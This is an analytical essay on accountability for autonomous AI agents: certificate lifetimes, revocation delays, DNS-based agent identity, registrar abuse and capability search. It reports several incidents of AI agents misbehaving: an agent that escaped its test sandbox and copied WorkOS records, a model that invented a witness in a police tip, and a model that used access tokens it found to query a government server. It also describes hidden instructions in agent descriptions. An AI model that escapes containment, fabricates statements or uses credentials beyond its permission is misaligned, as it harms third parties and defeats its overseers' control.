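The web's other answer was to let certificates expire sooner. The first version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules allowed them to last 60 months. In April 2025, the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a schedule for shortening the maximum lifetime. Twenty-five CAs voted for it, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five CAs abstained. The maximum was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200. It will fall to 100 days next year and to 47 on 15 March 2029, as Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* sets out. By then, a CA will also have to repeat its check of who controls a domain if the last one is more than ten days old.

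Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last only six days. A SegmentFault summary of Ivan Ristić's security newsletter presents them as the better replacement for OCSP. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, a 398-day certificate will work for another 199 days on average, a 47-day certificate for about 23, and a six-day certificate for three.

The ballot argues that revocation depends on too many parties. Someone has to report the problem, the CA has to act, a server has to publish the new status, and the browser has to obtain it. The Baseline Requirements have always required CAs to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, yet the ballot notes that CAs don't consistently do so, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. Expiry needs only a date in the certificate and a working clock in the browser, and the ballot calls validity periods "incredibly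 reliable" by comparison.

This history supports NANDA's choice of short credentials. Limiting exposure to five minutes would be a great improvement on six days, and the limit would hold even if an attacker blocked every status server. Raskar and colleagues could claim this without promising sub-second revocation.

But expiry stops only those who can't renew. Someone who steals a website's key but doesn't control the domain can't get a new certificate. An operator whose agent overcharges customers still controls its domain, and its software will renew the certificate automatically. A five-minute credential gives the issuer more chances to refuse renewal, but the issuer has no reason to refuse until it learns about the overcharging.

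### The targets in ANS

The ANS draft gives separate time limits for different parts of its system. These are design targets, not measurements:

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Enter an event in the transparency log | Under 500 milliseconds (median) |
| Process a new registration for activation | Under 2 minutes (median) |
| Publish the revocation of an identity certificate | Under 5 minutes |
| Detect a change in an agent's DNS records | Under 24 hours |

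Courtney and colleagues include a sample alert in which an agent's DNS record now directs clients to a card on malicious-site.example.com. Under the draft's target, a monitor could take almost a day to notice the change, and publishing a revocation would then take up to five minutes. A faster revocation service would do little for clients that had already used the false card.

The draft also sets no time limit for the Registration Authority to collect reports from several monitors and confirm them. Waiting for several reports prevents a competitor from running a monitor and removing an honest agent from search results with one false report. The Registration Authority can also reverse a mistaken removal, but removal doesn't protect a client that already has the agent's address and never consults a search service.

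ANS brings back soft-fail for clients that check the log. Under the draft, a client that can't reach the log falls back on the certificate and DNS checks and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore reduce a Gold check to a Silver one. A client can also avoid contacting the log by accepting a signed receipt that the agent attaches to its Trust Card. The receipt proves only that the registration entered the log, so a client that relies on it alone could miss a later revocation.

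Removing the DNS records takes time too. In the draft's example, the Registration Authority returns a list of records for the operator to delete after a revocation. The sample records have a TTL of one hour, so some resolvers could keep returning them for up to an hour after the operator deletes them, and a dishonest operator might not delete them at all.

### How many actions get through

The delays before clients stop dealing with a faulty agent add up. If the agent takes *r* actions a second, the number it can take after the fault begins is at most

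*r* × (detection time + publication time + storage time)

where storage time is how long a client may reuse an old answer. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second. Someone needs an hour to detect the fault, the revocation takes five minutes to publish, and clients store answers for one minute:

| Delay | Seconds | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Publication | 300 | 3,000 |
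| Stored answers | 60 | 600 |
| Total | 3,960 | 39,600 |

The index would prevent 2,990 of these actions, or about 7.6%, by publishing revocations in one second instead of five minutes. The operator would prevent 18,000 by detecting the fault in half an hour instead of an hour.

The value of fast publication depends on how fast detection is:

| Detection time | Total actions | Share prevented by publishing in one second |
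|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3,700 | 81% |
| 1 hour | 39,600 | 7.6% |
| 24 hours | 867,600 | 0.3% |

NANDA's emphasis on speed makes sense for faults that software can detect in seconds, such as one key signing requests from two continents at once. Many others take far longer to notice. OpenAI took three days to begin withdrawing the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and a customer may not notice an overcharge until the end of the month. Finding out who runs the agent can also take time.

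A count of actions also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Most of the 39,600 might be harmless lookups, but the first action after the fault begins could be a $50,000 transfer to a thief, and even instant revocation would come too late to stop it.

### Stopping an agent without the index

Payment cards once had a problem much like the web's. Card companies sent shops printed lists of stolen card numbers, and a thief could use a card until the next list arrived. Now a shop's terminal usually sends the card number and the amount to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines the payment within seconds. If the cardholder reports a theft, the bank can decline the next payment without having to notify shops.

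An agent's payments can work the same way. The agent asks a payment company to make each transfer, and the company checks the amount, the recipient and the agent's current permissions before it sends any money. Once someone has reported a fault, the company can refuse the next request without waiting for a revocation to be published or for stored answers to expire.

Like OCSP, this is a live check, but it is much harder to skip because an agent can't move the money without the payment company. If the company's systems fail, the payment normally waits, whereas a browser could open a page without hearing from the CA. The company can also apply the $200 refund limit from the previous section to a fault nobody has noticed yet.

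Requiring approval for each action has drawbacks. The approving company sees every transaction, which raises the same privacy concern as OCSP did. Approval also takes time, so it suits ten payments an hour better than ten database queries a second. And it covers only actions that pass through someone who can refuse them, so it may not stop an agent from giving a customer bad advice.

For frequent actions, a service can rely on short-lived permission tokens. A token is a signed file that lets the agent do something specific, such as read invoices for the next minute. The service checks the signature and expiry time itself, without contacting anyone for each request. Suppose the agent in the example above needs a new token every minute, and the issuer stops providing them as soon as someone detects the fault. The agent can then take at most 600 more actions, compared with 3,600 after detection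 if clients rely on the index.

*Upgrade or Switch* objects that tokens lasting minutes expire too slowly when an agent delegates work to a helper that misbehaves. The issuer can shorten the tokens' lifetime, but then it has to issue more of them. It can also limit the number of actions they allow. If an agent's tokens allow a total of 1,000 actions a day, an agent running at its full speed of 10 actions a second has to stop after 100 seconds, even if no one has noticed a fault. The service or the issuer has to count the actions, and someone will have to raise the limit when a legitimate agent needs more on a busy day.

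An operator can also stop the agent where it runs by ending its process and disabling its keys, or by asking the cloud provider to cut off the machine. This takes effect within seconds for every customer, including those that never check an index. But the operator has to find every copy of the agent, and it can't recall work the agent has already passed to another company's agent.

Raskar and colleagues want the index to enforce kill switches. The design in *Beyond DNS* makes this difficult, because two agents that have connected through the index don't need it again until their session expires. Removing an agent from the index would keep new customers from finding it, but existing customers could continue dealing with it. To end a session early, a customer would have to recheck the agent's status during the session, or the agent's host would have to stop the agent.

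Index revocation is most useful when a dishonest operator runs the agent on its own machines. The operator of the look-alike supplier site won't stop its own agent, and its next victim has had no earlier dealings with it. If the Registration Authority has revoked the look-alike's registration, the victim's payment agent can find out before it sends $50,000, as long as it checks the current status and refuses to pay when it gets no answer. A company could require this check for large transfers, which can usually wait until the log is back online, and let its agents look up delivery dates without the check.

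## Finding out who answers for an agent that acts on its own

A payment agent can check a supplier's registration before calling the supplier because it knows which name to look up. DNS and web certificates likewise identify a site to the browser, but the site gets little information about the visitor beyond an IP address. This suited the web because people usually had to log in before doing something important, such as moving money.

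An autonomous agent is often the visitor, opening pages, filling in forms and sending requests to organisations that may never have heard of an agent index. Even an organisation that checked an index on every request would need a name to look up, and the agent doesn't have to give one.

### How a caller can identify itself

Some sites already check a few automated visitors by IP address. Google, for example, lets site owners use DNS to confirm that a crawler using the name Googlebot comes from Google's network. This check is much less useful for agents, because thousands of them with different operators may share one cloud provider's addresses.

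A caller can instead present a client certificate, which works like a website's certificate in reverse. The server requests it during the connection, and the caller proves that it holds the matching key. An ANS agent can use its identity certificate this way. Client certificates work well between companies that have agreed on a CA, but strangers usually haven't, and the public CAs are phasing these certificates out. Let's Encrypt set 2026 as the year it would stop issuing certificates for client use, because Google's root program aims to limit web certificates to websites.

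A signed web request includes proof of where it came from. Under a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, the caller signs chosen parts of the request, such as the destination and the time. Cloudflare helped develop a version for bots, in which the request also names the domain where the caller publishes its public keys. The site receiving the request fetches the key and checks the signature, which expires soon so that a thief can't reuse it for long.

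A valid signature shows that the caller holds a key, but the site's operator may also want to know who is responsible for the caller. *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes publishing this in a signed text record. The owner of billing-agent-acme.example would add one at _dnsid.billing-agent-acme.example. The record gives the domain of the accountable party and points to two sets of public keys, a status page, and an append-only log. The owner's key signs the record, and the agent's key signs what the agent sends. The two keys must differ so that someone who steals the agent's key can impersonate the agent but can't change who is accountable for it.

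A site that receives a call from this agent would check it as follows:

1. It fetches the record and verifies the owner's signature.
2. It makes the agent prove that it holds its own key. DNSid leaves the method to other standards, and a signed request would be one way.
3. It retrieves the log entry that created the identity, which both the owner and the agent must have signed. An agent therefore can't name a company that never agreed to answer for it.
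4. It queries the status page and goes ahead only if the agent is active. If the page doesn't respond, the site must not assume that all is well, which makes the rule stricter than the soft-fail checks that browsers used for revoked certificates.

The log also keeps old entries. If the agent signs a financial report and its owner then shuts it down, an auditor can still find out months later who was accountable on the day it signed. A current DNS record couldn't show that, because the domain might have a new owner.

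Ihsanullah works at Identity Digital, which runs many domain endings and spun the project out in September as a company called Known. The draft favours a separate registered domain for each agent, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* notes that the domain industry has a commercial interest in such proposals. That interest is a weak reason to doubt the design, which also works with free subdomains. According to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*, DNSid was still one person's draft as of December 2026, and the Internet Engineering Task Force had not adopted it.

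DNSid is voluntary, so an owner may publish no record and a site may never ask for one. Ihsanullah also warns that a missing record doesn't show that nobody is accountable. Two related drafts have much the same limit. *Groundmark Core* (2026) covers agents that present themselves to another party. *ApertoID* (Ferro, 2026) would let a domain owner list its authorised agents and say how sites should treat unauthorised ones. This would help a site reject a stranger who claims to be Acme's agent, but a stranger could avoid the check by not claiming to represent anyone.

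### The agent that copied WorkOS's sales records

On 30 October 2026, an employee at WorkOS, which sells login and identity software, noticed unusually heavy use of a system connected to an internal sales tool. Someone had copied records in bulk, including customers' phone numbers, account histories and excerpts from sales calls. WorkOS reported in its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), that the intruder had used an AI-assisted hacking framework, but it didn't name a culprit.

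A security researcher read the notice and came forward. An AI agent had escaped from its isolated test environment while the researcher was running cybersecurity benchmarks. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS staff and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's timestamps and request details with the company's logs. The researcher told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared.

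CircleID presents this as the gap ANS and DNSid aim to fill, since the agent entered another company's systems with nothing to show who answered for it. That describes the problem well, but an index entry would probably not have solved it. The researcher had little reason to register an agent that was never supposed to leave its test environment. Even if the agent had been registered, the entry would have identified it only if it signed its requests while breaking in. An operator can use a network gateway to sign everything an agent sends, but an agent that escapes its test environment may well have bypassed the gateway too.

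If the agent had somehow signed its requests, WorkOS could have contacted the researcher on 30 October. Instead it waited at least four days without knowing whether criminals had its customers' data. Earlier contact would have helped, but it would not have prevented the loss of the records.

Better access controls would have helped more. The tool was open to the internet, accepted a predictable credential intended for developers, and didn't limit the number of requests. The agent first got in on 25 October, five days before anyone noticed. WorkOS concluded that proper controls would have reduced or prevented the damage. Such a tool should admit only the company's own staff and systems, which WorkOS can identify without a worldwide index of agents.

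### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case began on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and perform tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

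The notification email went to spam, and no detective saw the tip. Anthropic found the tip in its own records on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police department called the delay unacceptable.

An index entry could have been more useful here than at WorkOS because this agent hadn't escaped. Anthropic controlled the test and could have made its browsing software sign every request as an Anthropic test agent. If the police site had refused tips from declared agents, it would then have rejected this one within a second. Without such a rule, the signed tip would still have gone into the spam folder.

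Signatures could also expose repeated misuse. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) relays press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. If all 20 had carried the same signature, the department's software could have linked them and blocked the rest after the first few.

Most of the delay, though, happened because Anthropic didn't read its own test records sooner. It could have learned from them, without an index, that it ran the agent.

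Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some in which Claude got past a token or fee that protected data. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of these, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. Tokens like these work for whoever holds them, so a valid token doesn't identify the caller. A signature made with the caller's own private key would be harder for someone else to produce, as long as the key isn't left in a file that others can read.

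### Refusing callers that give no name

An escaped or hostile agent can leave out its credentials, so caller identity protects a site only if the site refuses callers without it. But a site often can't tell an unidentified agent from a person, because an agent can operate an ordinary browser. So in practice, a rule against unidentified agents requires people to prove who they are, or at least that they are human.

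Police tip forms leave the name optional because some witnesses are afraid. If the Philadelphia police had required a verified identity, they would have stopped Claude's tip, but they might also have lost a real witness to a murder. Whistleblowers and people looking for help with an abusive partner have similar reasons not to give a name.

Small operators would face other burdens. To use DNSid, a hobbyist needs a domain, two sets of keys, web addresses that serve the keys and the agent's status, and a log. A hosting platform can provide all this, but DNSid then makes the platform accountable for its users' agents. The platform would therefore have good reason to ask for identity documents or to turn away anyone whose project looks odd.

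Email offers a milder precedent. Since 2024, Gmail has applied stricter DNS authentication rules to anyone who sends it more than 5,000 messages a day than to smaller senders. A site could likewise let unidentified callers read public pages and make a few requests, but require a signature for heavy use. Such a threshold might well have stopped the bulk copying at WorkOS, but not the false tip, which was a single form. If a police department wants to keep tips anonymous, the best it can do is probably to refuse agents that declare themselves and have a person review the remaining tips.

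Ihsanullah offers a compromise in which an agent can have a meaningless name, such as agent-7f3a9c2b.example, which a site can recognise, block and report without learning who owns the agent. Finding out may require the registrar, the registry or a court. The owner stays private until there is a serious reason to look, which seems about right, but this works only if the registrar knows who its customer is.

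### What registrars know about their customers

Registrars have long had to collect contact details, and for years they published them in a directory called Whois, but many of the details were wrong. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2005 that 2.31 million domain names, or about 5%, had patently false data in at least one required field. In 2010 the research organisation NORC, working for ICANN, applied a much stricter test that included contacting registrants to confirm their details, and only 23% of the records passed. Some of the errors were innocent, since people move house and forget to update a record, but registrars also earned the same fee whether or not a registrant gave a real name.

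Since 2013, ICANN's standard contract has required registrars to verify a registrant's email address or phone number. In May 2018, when the EU's data protection law took effect, ICANN let registrars hide most contact data from the public. The consulting firm Interisle calculated in 2021 that the public directory did not identify 86.5% of registrants, up from 24% before the change. Those figures include customers who pay a proxy service to appear in their place.

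Hiding the data was a reasonable way to protect private people, whose home addresses had been open to stalkers and spammers. The registrar still has whatever the customer typed and can give it to the police or a court. But a company that wants to stop an agent immediately may wait weeks and then receive a false address.

When an agent registers a name for itself, the registrar's checks prove even less. An agent with an email account and a payment card can fill in the form and click the link in the verification email. Registrars use that link to confirm that they can reach the registrant, but an agent's click would prove only that software had read the message. The agent might also invent contact details to finish the task, much as Claude invented a witness.

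Ihsanullah defines accountability as ending with a real organisation or person, "not another agent", but no step in the protocol checks that it does. An agent that registered its own domain could publish a DNSid record naming that domain as the accountable party. Every signature would be valid, but the trail would end at registration details the agent had entered itself.

The payment may be a better way than the form to find out who is responsible for an agent. A card issuer has usually checked its customer's identity, and stands to lose money if the customer doesn't exist. An index could therefore require an identified person or company to pay for each account, and keep that name private unless there is a complaint. An established operator could then answer for its agents with its own money. As with the retailer discussed earlier, this often matters more than evidence about how the agents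 behave.

### When cancelling was free

Until 2008, a registrar could cancel a new .com name within five days and get the registry's fee back. The refund let people correct typing errors, but speculators used it for what became known as domain tasting. They registered huge numbers of names automatically, put advertisements on them, and counted the visitors. Within five days they cancelled all but the few names that seemed likely to earn more than a year's fee.

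Bob Parsons, then GoDaddy's chief executive, reported that registrars cancelled 51.5 million of the 55.1 million names registered in February 2007, or about 93%, within the five days.

ICANN responded by making registrars pay for excessive cancellations. From July 2008, each registrar could cancel up to 10% of its new registrations or 50 names, whichever was greater, free each month. For each name above that limit, the registrar paid ICANN 20 cents. From April 2009, it also lost the registry's fee, which was just under $7 for .com. Testing a million names a month, which had cost a speculator almost nothing, now cost up to $200,000 under the first rule and several million dollars under the second. ICANN reported that these cancellations fell by 99.7% between June 2008 and April 2009.

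If registration in an agent index were free, an agent could register 10,000 identities, try a slightly different sales pitch or fraud with each, and drop those that drew complaints. Speculators' scripts already did this with domain names in 2007, without any AI, but they couldn't have written a convincing description for every identity, as an agent could.

The remedy is harder to copy, because a domain's owner pays a yearly fee for the domain but can create any number of subdomains for free. An index could charge for each entry, but ANS requires a new registration whenever an agent's software changes. The fee would therefore fall most heavily on operators that report their changes honestly, and a charge of 20 cents per version would give them a small reason to leave some versions unregistered.

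ICANN's allowance suggests a way around this, because it charged for abandoned names and left ordinary registrations alone. An index could make new versions of an existing agent free, and charge an operator that drops more than, say, a tenth of its new agents within a month. It should count all agents under one registered domain together, so that an operator can't avoid the charge by spreading them across subdomains.

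A name's age also helps against disposable names. Under DNSid, a replacement identity starts with an empty history, and Ihsanullah expects others to treat that as a signal. A fraudster who drops a name after each complaint would then always look new. But so would an honest beginner, and a patient fraudster can register 1,000 names today and leave them unused for a year.

### What attracts malicious registrations

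ICANN later paid for a study of why criminals prefer some registrars to others. The study, *INFERMAL* (2024), short for Inferential Analysis of Maliciously Registered Domains, came from the research firm KOR Labs. It compared the names that criminals registered with the prices and practices of the registrars that sold them. These were its main estimates:

| Feature of the registrar | Change in malicious registrations |
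|---|---|
| Price lower by one dollar | 49% more |
| Free extras such as web hosting | 88% more |
| An API for creating accounts or registering names | 401% more |
| Strict conditions for registration | 63% fewer |

A 401% increase means about five times as many malicious names. If the price effect compounds, a three-dollar discount goes with about 3.3 times as many (1.49³). These are statistical associations, so they don't prove that removing an API would cut abuse by four-fifths. Criminals who lost access at one registrar might move to another. APIs also serve honest customers who buy in bulk, such as hosting companies.

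The API result is a concern for an index of autonomous agents, which almost has to offer registration by software because its customers are software. Low registration prices would also make sense, because an operator may run thousands of agents. Both features would make the index useful, but among domain registrars they are associated with abuse.

A registrar can slow down a script by requiring a step that normally needs a person, such as solving a visual puzzle. This is a weak barrier to a capable agent, and it also hinders honest agents. Registration limits that grow with an account's record seem more promising. A new customer could register up to ten agents through the API in its first month, and up to 1,000 after six months without a confirmed complaint. A bank with 5,000 agents to register on its first day could ask the index's staff to check it first.

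ICANN's community hasn't settled the matter for domain names. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops ICANN's policy for endings such as .com, voted in December 2025 to start work on safeguards for unrestricted API access. Its council put another proposal first, and work on the safeguards will begin when the council decides the time is right, according to the GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026).

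### Checking a customer's other names

Under ICANN's current contract, a registrar that learns of a phishing site has to deal with that domain, but it doesn't have to check whether the same customer has others. A criminal who loses one domain can therefore keep using the rest. In August 2026, a GNSO working group proposed requiring registrars with good evidence of abuse to check associated domains too.

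The registrar would look for names with the same account, similar spelling, shared name servers or other signs of coordination. It could do this without collecting more data. The working group warned against assuming too much from a single link, since unrelated customers may use the same reseller or privacy service. It rejected a fixed deadline in favour of "promptly", and proposed a review after two years. These preliminary recommendations still needed approval from the GNSO's council and ICANN's board.

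The check covers only one registrar's customers. If a criminal has 500 phishing domains at one registrar, a report on one of them could expose the other 499, but if the domains are spread evenly across ten registrars, the same report exposes at most 49 others. An agent that registers names through APIs could easily spread them this way, because opening ten accounts is hardly more work for it than opening one. Indexes that adopted the rule would need to share confirmed reports, and then one index's mistake could shut an innocent operator out of all of them.

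An agent index would also have to change what triggers the check. ICANN's definition of DNS abuse covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (sending visitors to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these. It does not cover an agent that overcharges customers or files false police reports.

A second, more important change would be to the GNSO proposal's exemption for compromised domains, meaning names that someone registered honestly and an attacker later took over. The exemption makes sense for websites because, if a criminal breaks into a bakery's site, the registrar has little reason to suspect the bakery's other domains.

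For agents, the exemption could cover the cases that most need a check. The researcher whose agent entered WorkOS meant no harm, so the agent was more like a compromised domain than a criminal's. But an operator's agents often share a model, instructions and tools. If one escapes because of a flaw in the test environment, others in that environment may escape too. The index or the operator should therefore check related agents even if the operator is honest. It should also treat agents that share software as related, although a registrar has no reason to do this for websites.

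### When an agent creates helpers

Suppose support.example.com falls behind with its work and starts 200 helper agents, and one of them leaks a customer's data. The customer needs to trace the helper to its operator. DNSid allows a delegation log entry that records the agent that handed over the work, the agent that received it, the limits on the task and an end date. With this entry, an investigator could find support.example.com in one step and then check the other 199 helpers.

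These entries are optional, so only careful operators would make them, but an investigator is more likely to need to trace a careless operator's agents.

DNSid gives the owner some control over which helpers receive names. Creating an identity requires the owner's key, so an agent that has only its own key can't register helpers in the owner's name without asking. But an operator that starts thousands of helpers a day will want to automate its approval, and then the agent can in effect register whatever it likes. The operator could limit the damage by setting a maximum, such as 200 active helpers, in the software that holds the key.

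Many helpers don't need names of their own. If an operator starts 200 new helpers every hour and each works for ten minutes, naming them all creates 4,800 identities a day, nearly all of them already out of use. As with copies of an agent, one public name for the group and a private record of which helper did what would usually be enough. Ihsanullah takes the same approach to hosting platforms, which trace an action to a user through their internal records.

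An escaped agent would follow none of these rules. It could start copies of itself on rented machines without telling its owner or any index. But each copy still needs a computer and a model, and normally someone pays for them. The cloud company and the model provider can link the copies through the account billed for them and shut them down, even if no copy ever identified itself. This would be much harder if the agent ran a freely available model on machines it had broken into.

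## Looking up a known name against searching for a capability

An investigator tracing an escaped agent through a cloud account starts with something specific to look up, as does a payment agent checking a supplier it already knows. But a client often knows only what it needs done. For example, a company may want an agent to translate a contract in French but not know which agents exist.

Resolution finds the address that belongs to a known name. Search starts from a need and returns a list of candidates, usually ranked. A lookup of support.example.com has one correct answer, whatever the name's holder has published, while a request for "an agent that translates French" may have thousands of acceptable answers and no correct order for them.

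### Why the DNS has nothing to rank

The DNS could stay neutral largely because registering a name settles who controls it before anyone looks it up. Only one registrant can hold example.com at a time, usually whoever registered it first. That registrant decides what a lookup returns, and the registry doesn't have to judge whether the site is any good. Some DNS records contain a priority number, but the registrant sets it, and it orders only the registrant's own servers.

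This also makes a wrong answer fairly easy to recognise. *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes DNS lookups as deterministic, meaning that the same query to the same zone returns the same records until the publisher changes them. If the registrant signs the records, a client can check that nobody altered them on the way.

### What a search has to judge

To handle the request for a French translator, the team building an index has to decide whether a general office assistant that handles forty languages counts, and whether an agent that specialises in French contracts should rank above a cheaper one. The team also has to decide how far to trust the agents' descriptions, because operators write their own. Two honest teams could build indexes that rank the same agents differently without either being wrong.

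For capability searches, search engines and app stores are a nearer precedent than the DNS. Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so site owners filled their pages with repeated or hidden keywords. Google gave weight to links from other sites, and people began to sell links. App developers have bought fake reviews. Search engines and app stores also sell top positions in their results, whereas a rival can't pay to appear in place of example.com in a DNS lookup.

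Companies are already developing search for AI agents. In June 2026, eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and GitHub, published a draft specification called Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*. Microsoft announced that GitHub was also launching an "agent finder" at the same time to let GitHub's coding assistant find and call tools while it works.

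*Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (ARD; Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate search service because most models choose a tool by reading a description of every available one, which stops working when there are thousands. Under ARD, operators publish catalogue files on their own websites, and registries collect them. A client sends a sentence such as "find me a flight booking agent" and gets back matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100. Courtney is also the lead author of the ANS draft, which leaves search to services like these.

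Bu and colleagues warn that clients must not treat the score as a rating of trust or safety. The warning is right but will be hard to heed, because a client that simply takes the top result is using the score to choose which agent it deals with.

Operators can also manipulate the score. An operator can include two to five sample queries in its catalogue entry, and registries use them to rank the entry. Web pages once had a similar field, the keywords tag, and site owners abused it so much that Google ignores it when ranking pages. Suppose 1,000 agents offer French translation and ten of them are fraudulent. A client that picked at random would have a 1% chance of choosing a fraud. But fraudsters can keep rewriting their entries until they rank well, while honest operators just describe what they sell. If all ten fraudsters succeed, they fill the first page of results, which holds ten entries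 by default.

Clients can narrow a search, for example to agents with a particular security audit. The filter matches what each agent's entry declares, and the entry links to the audit report. Unless the registry or the client checks that report, the filter excludes honest operators without an audit but not operators that falsely claim one.

Agent search adds a risk that early web search didn't have. A language model, rather than a person, reads the results, and it may follow instructions hidden in a description, such as one to disregard every other result. Mozley and colleagues warn about hostile instructions like these in the files that describe agents' abilities.

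A program can skip every result labelled as an advertisement more reliably than a person can, which might make paid placement easier to handle but would also give registries a strong reason not to label advertisements. In the specification's sample results, each entry has a score and the address of the registry it came from, but no field for payment.

ARD's backers don't plan one official ranking. InfoQ (2026) reports that Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, expects many discovery services that differ in what they index, whom they serve and how they rank. Having many services is probably the best available protection against a biased index, since a client can try another. But unlike the DNS, this arrangement could leave an operator ranked first in one service and missing from the next, with nobody to appeal to except the companies that run the services.

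### The meeting in Vienna

At a session in Vienna on 21 July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, considered whether to work on agent discovery. The slides for the proposed group, DAWN, titled *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities*, gave one AI agent finding another with specific capabilities as a main use case. Zhang notes that an earlier requirements draft also included capability-based discovery.

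According to notes from the IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla asked whether the group really meant to answer questions such as who on the internet can translate French to English, and later called discovery at internet scale "not plausible". Jonathan Rosenberg called the internet-scale problem unsolvable and wanted it excluded. He argued that the problem can be solved inside a company, and that existing directory standards already do something similar.

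Benjamin Schwartz suggested that the useful underlying question was "Can anyone here print a PDF?", and that existing standards might already answer it. An office has a few printers, the employer owns them all, and nearly any of them will do. A computer can list every one without ranking them, and there is little reason to doubt a printer's stated capabilities. *Zero-Configuration Agent Discovery* (Jakab and Brockners, 2026) proposes using the same standards to find agents on a local network.

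Others at the session thought that DAWN couldn't leave trust out. Muhammad Usama Sardar pointed out that some agents a client finds at internet scale might be malicious. Rachid Bouziane wanted the group to define trust before it defined discovery. Their objection is strong if the results can include anyone's agent. It is much weaker in Rosenberg's setting, where the employer has already decided, before the search begins, which agents are trustworthy enough to let in.

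The session ended with enough support to continue, according to APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026). In August, senior IETF members reviewed a draft of the group's charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). The draft limited discovery to within a local network, within one organisation, or "between organizations". Roman Danyliw blocked it, partly because he couldn't see how "between organizations" differed from the whole internet. Mohamed Boucadair asked whether discovery would always start from a name the client already knew.

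The IETF approved the final charter in October, as *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). The group had been called Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities, so its new title reflects the narrower aim. The charter covers three settings:

- a local network, such as all the agents in a shop
- an organisation, such as all the agents an employer offers its staff
- parties that already have a relationship of trust, such as example.org and its customers

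It leaves out ranking, searching across the wider internet, identity management, and any evaluation of trust beyond the secure exchange of information. A later charter could add them.

This is good evidence that the DNS model doesn't extend to open search, because people who know that model well considered the idea and dropped it. It is weaker evidence that open search is impossible. Éric Vyncke, the IETF director responsible for the session, wanted a narrow scope partly so that the group would finish its work. Web search also works at internet scale without an IETF standard for how Google ranks pages. In Vienna, Toerless Eckert suggested a similar approach, collecting the descriptions in a large database and using an AI system to answer questions.

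### What the DNS proposals leave to others

Two proposals for publishing agents in the DNS separate lookup from search much as the charter does. One is DNS-AID, by Mozley and colleagues, who include engineers from Infoblox, Deutsche Telekom and Amazon. A client that has an agent's name gets the agent's connection details in one query. If the client can identify only the organisation, it looks up _index._agents.example.com, which leads to a list of that organisation's agents to choose from. If it has only a description of the task, it has to use an outside search service, which could build its catalogue by collecting organisations' lists.

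Verisign's proposal, *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026), defines two types of DNS record. An AIDISCA record holds an agent's protocol, capabilities, address and certificate data. An AIINDEX record lists the agents that a domain's owner wants to advertise. Clients must reject either record if its DNS signature fails validation.

The capabilities are free text. The draft's sample agent lists "hotel-booking,itinerary", but another hotel might write "room-reservation", and the DNS would treat the two as unrelated strings. Someone outside the DNS has to work out that the two terms mean the same thing.

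In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026), Seethiraju and colleagues also tested whether all this fits into one DNS reply. They used 119,757 real service addresses and a catalogue of 62,739 MCP servers, and could detect declared tools for 13,607 of those servers. They estimated a reply of 1,026 bytes, under the recommended limit of 1,232. The estimate allows 494 characters for capabilities, so an agent could use about 700 before its reply exceeded the limit. At least 95% of the servers with declared tools would fit. The top 1% needed more than 1,900 characters, so their clients would have to fall back on a slower connection.

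That is a solid case for using the DNS to look up agents. But the calculation covers only what happens after a client has chosen an agent, so it doesn't support using the DNS to choose one. *DN-ANR* (2026), another DNS-based proposal, also puts search engines and registries outside its scope.

| Design | What the client starts with | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| DNS-AID | An agent's name or an organisation's domain | Search by capability, the format of the organisation's list, judgements of trust |
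| Verisign's records | An agent's name or an organisation's domain | Search, ranking, the meaning of capability labels |
| NANDA's July 2026 draft | A stable identity, such as an email address, and a registry to ask | Search by capability, reputation, contact between registries |
| ARD | A need, described in words | Judgements of trust, the agent's own login checks |

### How NANDA narrowed its index

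*Beyond DNS*, in which Raskar and colleagues proposed the NANDA index, calls DNS a bottleneck and argues that an open internet of agents could not develop within its constraints. Speed is a large part of the case. But the NANDA index is also a lookup system, and the paper lists limited "rich search" as a drawback of the index's small records.

By 2026 they were considering a different problem. *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web* starts from the fact that many directories exist and a client may not know which to use. *Federated Resolution for AI Agent Discovery Using AI Catalog and NandaIndex*, a draft by Raskar, Sharaf and Chari dated 19 July 2026, defines a protocol to address this. The index can point a client to any of six types of target, including a DNS-AID record, an ARD search service or another index. By default, the client can follow at most eight such steps.

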